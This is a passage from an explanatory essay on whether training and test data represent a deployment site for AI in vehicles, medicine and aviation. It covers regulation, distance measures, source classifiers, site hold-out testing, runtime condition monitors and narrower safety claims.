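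ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers AI in road vehicles, comes closest to defining premise 2. It defines data as representative if their distribution "corresponds to the information in the environment of the phenomenon to be captured" and they are free of biases (quoted in Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*). Freedom from bias could include premise 3, but engineers can check only for biases they have thought of. The document also leaves it to other standards or experts to set the boundaries between categories such as light and heavy rain.

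Article 10 of the EU's AI Act legally requires representative data for high-risk systems. Paragraph 3 (European Commission, *Article 10*) requires training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. Paragraph 4 requires the data to take account of the particular features of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the intended purpose demands. A move from Boston to Singapore would change the geographical setting. The functional setting could include what a clinic does with a photograph that the software rejects, which a comparison of patients alone would miss.

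The Article does not define "sufficiently". It also lets a developer meet paragraph 3 with a combination of datasets, even though pooling two hospitals' X-rays made the pneumonia network's internal test less reliable.

Under *Recital 122* of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, authorities should presume that developers comply with the relevant part of the data rules if they train and test a system on data reflecting its intended setting. This favours local data, but developers still have to show somehow that their data reflect the setting.

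The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Cars mostly fall under separate EU approval rules, so Article 10 does not apply to them directly.

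### An argument that German images suit British roads

Paterson and colleagues illustrate AMLAS with a detector that finds road signs for a car on British roads, using images from Germany. The table summarizes their claims and evidence. The last column, which does not come from their paper, adds possible defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or insufficient despite the evidence.

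| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The images resemble those from the car's own camera | The cameras differ, but their performance is comparable and their resolution identical | Different colour processing or compression changes the detector's output |
| All the signs in the images appear on British roads | Staff remove images of signs that Britain does not use | Signs that only Britain uses are still missing |
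| The labels are accurate | Labelling staff had training, and the team checked a random sample | A label is correct in Germany and wrong in Britain |
| Every sign has an equal number of images | The team merged rare wildlife signs into one class and removed surplus speed signs | The average score does not reflect the mix of signs on British roads |
| The images cover every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage | The team added synthetic images of heavy rain | The detector copes with synthetic rain but not with real rain |

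The defeater for the label claim concerns premise 4, that the task is the same. A German sign with 30 in a red circle limits cars to 30 km/h, or about 19 mph. The British sign looks much the same but means 30 mph. If the German labels record the limit in km/h, a car that relies on them will drive at 19 mph in 30 mph traffic. Checking a random sample of the labels would not reveal the problem, because every label is correct for the road where the photograph was taken.

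The six features in the coverage claim have three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations for every kind of sign. One image of each combination would satisfy the claim as written, but would provide almost no information about how often the detector fails in those conditions.

None of the five claims covers the position of the signs. Signs usually stand on the right of the road in Germany and on the left in Britain, so the detector may have learned to expect them on the right. Engineers could test this by moving signs to the other side of the image and checking whether the detection rate changes, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on X-rays.

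A team can respond to a defeater only after someone has identified it. They can then collect evidence against it, change the system or the claim, or record it as an accepted risk.

### Measuring the match

Total variation distance is a common measure of how far a set of test cases differs from a site. Suppose an analyst sorts the cases into categories, and let *p*(*k*) be the share of test cases in category *k* and *q*(*k*) the share at the site. The distance is

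*D* = ½ × sum over categories of |*p*(*k*) − *q*(*k*)|

Total variation distance runs from 0, for identical proportions, to 1, for no overlap. If a test suite has 70% clear weather, 20% rain and 10% snow, while the site has 50%, 25% and 25%, the distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.20. One test case in five would have to change category for the suite to match the site.

The distance limits how much a change in the mix can affect accuracy. If a model is right 98% of the time in clear weather, 90% in rain and 70% in snow, its accuracy is 93.6% on the suite and 89.0% at the site. The gap cannot exceed the distance multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the best and worst categories, here 0.20 × 28, or 5.6 percentage points. This limit depends on premise 3 because it assumes that the model's accuracy in each kind of weather is the same in both places.

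The distance also depends on the list of categories. Suppose all the snow in the suite is light, while the site has 5% light snow and 20% heavy snow. If all snow is one category, the distance is still 0.20, but if light and heavy snow are separate categories, it is 0.25. Merging categories never raises the distance, so a developer can report a better match by using a cruder list.

Checking one property at a time can miss an even larger mismatch. Suppose half of the driving at a site is in rain and half is at night, and rain is equally likely by day and by night. A test suite split equally between rainy days and clear nights matches the site on both properties. But across the four combinations of weather and time of day, the distance between the suite and the site is 0.5, and the suite contains no rainy nights.

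Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, checked simulated data one property at a time for an aircraft system that avoids mid-air collisions. They compared the data with the distributions they expected, which came mainly from engineers' assumptions. The relative altitude of the two aircraft had good coverage, at 93% of the permitted range, but it did not follow the expected distribution. Most values lay within 500 feet of zero, while the range extended 2,800 feet either way.

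The two measures gave different grades for this parameter. Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises data that lack conditions the target distribution contains, was 1.04, graded "fail". Cramér's V, which measures the average size of the mismatch relative to the expected shares, was 0.17, graded "good". By the paper's formula, a V of 0.17 implies a total variation distance of at most 0.08, which is hard to reconcile with data so tightly bunched around zero, so the researchers may have scaled V differently.

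Stefani and colleagues say that their thresholds are engineering guidance, since Europe's aviation regulator requires evidence of representativeness but sets no numerical limits. They also tried the chi-squared test, a standard test of whether data fit an expected distribution. With almost two million rows, it rejected even a parameter that matched its target almost perfectly, because the test detects tiny differences in large samples.

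### Estimating conditions at the site

An analyst needs *q*(*k*) to calculate the distance, but sites seldom have a complete record of their conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore estimate a range for *q*(*k*). The analyst starts with a guess at the site's proportions, perhaps from national statistics, and chooses how many observations the guess should count for. The analyst then combines the guess with the real observations to calculate the proportions, and repeats this with the lowest and highest plausible weights for the guess to get the range.

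Suppose analysts record 20 clear, 10 rainy and 10 snowy days at the site, while regional records suggest 60%, 25% and 15%. If analysts give the regional records the same weight as 5 observed days, the estimated share of clear days is (5 × 0.60 + 20) / 45, or 51%. If they give them the weight of 20 days, it is 53%. The distance from the 70/20/10 suite is 0.19 in the first case and 0.17 in the second, so the method gives a range of 0.17 to 0.19.

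This range is too narrow because it reflects only doubt about how much to trust the regional records. With 40 days of observations, the true share of clear days could plausibly be between 35% and 65%, and the true distance could easily be 0.1 or 0.3.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues demonstrate the method on 1,600 invented driving scenarios in 32 categories, with extra emphasis on difficult conditions such as bad weather and night. They report distances from 0.001 to 0.005 and conclude that the suite is highly representative. That conclusion seems to result from how they set up the example. They give no separate observations from a site, and the distance doubles whenever the weight of the guess doubles, as it would if they had used the suite's own counts as the site's. The distance between the suite and the guess, calculated from the frequencies they state, is about 0.11. They describe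 the example as simplified and leave tests on realistic data to later work.

Engineers can also derive a system's operating conditions, called its operational design domain, from data. Experts usually write these conditions by hand, but they may struggle to describe how the conditions affect one another, such as how visibility limits an aircraft's landing speed. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) treats each recorded combination of conditions as a point. A new combination gets a score from each point, close to 1 if the two are similar and close to 0 if they are far apart. The method combines these scores as 1 minus the product of (1 − score), so scores of 0.5 and 0.4 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The combination is inside the domain if the result exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set using held-back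 valid records. If a combination known to be unsafe scores too high, the algorithm shrinks the reach of the points that contributed most.

A domain derived from the developer's own recordings will match those recordings, so the match is not evidence that the recordings also match a new city. Deriving the domain from recordings made in the new city is more useful, but this shows only which conditions occur there, not how often, because repeated records of the same conditions do not change the domain. The domain also includes only the properties that somebody chose to record.

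### What a distance of zero leaves out

Two datasets can match exactly on every listed property and have no overlap on an unlisted one. A test suite from Boston could match Singapore exactly on weather, road type, traffic and time of day, but people drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. Winkler's photographs of moles with and without surgical ink matched on patient, lesion and diagnosis, yet the classifier's false alarms more than tripled on the inked photographs.

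Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, tested how well a reasonable list of driving situations predicts a driving model's mistakes. They trained a planner on Singapore data and tested it in Boston. Their list had nine situations, such as approaching a crossing, entering a roundabout or following another vehicle. Each Boston scene scored higher if its combination of situations was common in the Singapore data, and lower if the scene was complex.

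Higher scores went with smaller errors, but the correlation was only about −0.09 to −0.10, so the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in error. The list does not include which side of the road traffic uses. Braat and colleagues suggest that missing context may explain the weak correlation, but they also point out that a planner can be right in an unfamiliar scene. In one low-scoring scene, the planner correctly predicted that the car would stay stopped behind another vehicle. The study is therefore good evidence that this list predicted errors poorly, but weaker evidence that missing properties were the reason.

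### Training a classifier to tell the datasets apart

Developers can look for differences they have not listed by training a classifier to tell whether an image came from the development data or the site. They train it on equal numbers of images from each source and test it on a balanced set of images it has not seen. The best possible accuracy is ½ + ½ × *D*, where *D* is the total variation distance between the two distributions of whole images.

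In the weather example, the best rule is to guess "test suite" for clear weather and "site" for anything else. This is right for 70% of the suite and 50% of the site, or 60% overall. That equals ½ + ½ × 0.20, where 0.20 is the distance between the suite and the site. If a classifier reaches 90% accuracy, the distance is at least 0.80. A hospital can run this check without knowing any patient's diagnosis.

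If a classifier can tell two datasets apart, they differ, but the difference may be harmless. Zech and colleagues could identify the hospital system from almost any X-ray, yet their pneumonia network did about as well in Indiana as on internal test data when pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals. A developer who rejected every dataset that a classifier could recognise would reject nearly all of them. Datasets may also differ when the classifier cannot tell them apart, because it may be too weak to find the difference and it cannot detect a different labelling rule.

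The classifier can also supply the weights for importance weighting, which still assumes covariate shift. If it gives a development image an 80% chance of coming from the site, that image counts 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times. But if the classifier is almost always right, hardly any development images resemble those from the site, and the weighted estimate is useless. Engineers then have to find the cue that separates the sources, change it in some images and check whether the medical or driving model's output changes.

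### Holding out whole sites

A developer with data from several hospitals can train on all but one of them, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. Each round is an external test, so it checks premise 3 more directly than any comparison of datasets.

The strength of the evidence depends on the number of hospitals, however many patients each one has. Suppose the model meets its target at all ten held-out hospitals. At 95% confidence, it could still miss the target at up to 26% of similar hospitals. To lower that limit to 5%, the developer would need to test 59 hospitals without a failure. The calculation assumes that the hospitals are a random sample of future customers, but those that share data are often large teaching hospitals.

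Each round trains a different model, and developers usually release one trained on all the hospitals, which has not been tested at a hospital left out of its training. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the training method than for the released model. This matters because D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained by the same method on the same data can behave differently under new conditions. A model can also pass this test by relying on cues that all the hospitals share, such as chest drains in patients with a collapsed lung.

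### Runtime monitoring

A system can check its operating conditions and stop or ask for help when they fall outside those its developers tested. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, designed such a monitor for a self-parking car. They worked backwards from a hazard, a collision with a pedestrian, to conditions that could cause it, such as fog, darkness and speed. They divided each condition into bands. Fog has five, the worst being visibility under 60 metres. While the car is moving, a probability model uses the current readings to estimate how likely the car's detector is to work correctly, with a measure of uncertainty.

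They also used simulated drives to refine the limits of safe operation, and the published rules show why someone has to review limits learned this way. With the same lighting, fog and sun angle, one rule puts speeds above about 44 km/h outside the safe domain, while another puts speeds above about 57 km/h inside it if there is little rain. Together, the rules imply that a car can become safer to operate by speeding up, which should not happen.

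Like a distance measure, the monitor covers only the conditions that engineers have listed. It can warn of fog but not of an unlisted difference between two makes of camera. Some monitors look for unusual inputs without a list but, like the source classifier, they can flag differences that are harmless.

Monitoring also works only if a safe response is available. Waymo's car in San Antonio detected the floodwater but did not stop, and when the retinal software in Thailand gave no result, patients had to make long journeys. An assurance case that relies on a monitor therefore needs evidence about false alarms, missed alarms and what happens after each alarm.

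### Narrowing the claim

Developers can also make a narrower claim. For example, they could replace "safe for chest X-rays in hospitals" with "version 3 is acceptably safe for flagging pneumonia on front-to-back X-rays of adult inpatients at this hospital, on its two current machines". Premise 1 is easier to justify for a narrow claim, because staff can describe one hospital far better than anyone can describe all hospitals. A local acceptance test can then check the other premises together. It also covers properties that nobody has listed, as long as they affect the cases in the sample.

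Every new site then needs its own evidence, so the developer loses much of the saving from building one model for many places. A developer can reduce the work by making one claim for a group of similar hospitals, but then has to show that the hospitals are alike in whatever affects the model, which is premise 3. Narrow claims also go out of date sooner, for example when a hospital replaces one of its two machines.
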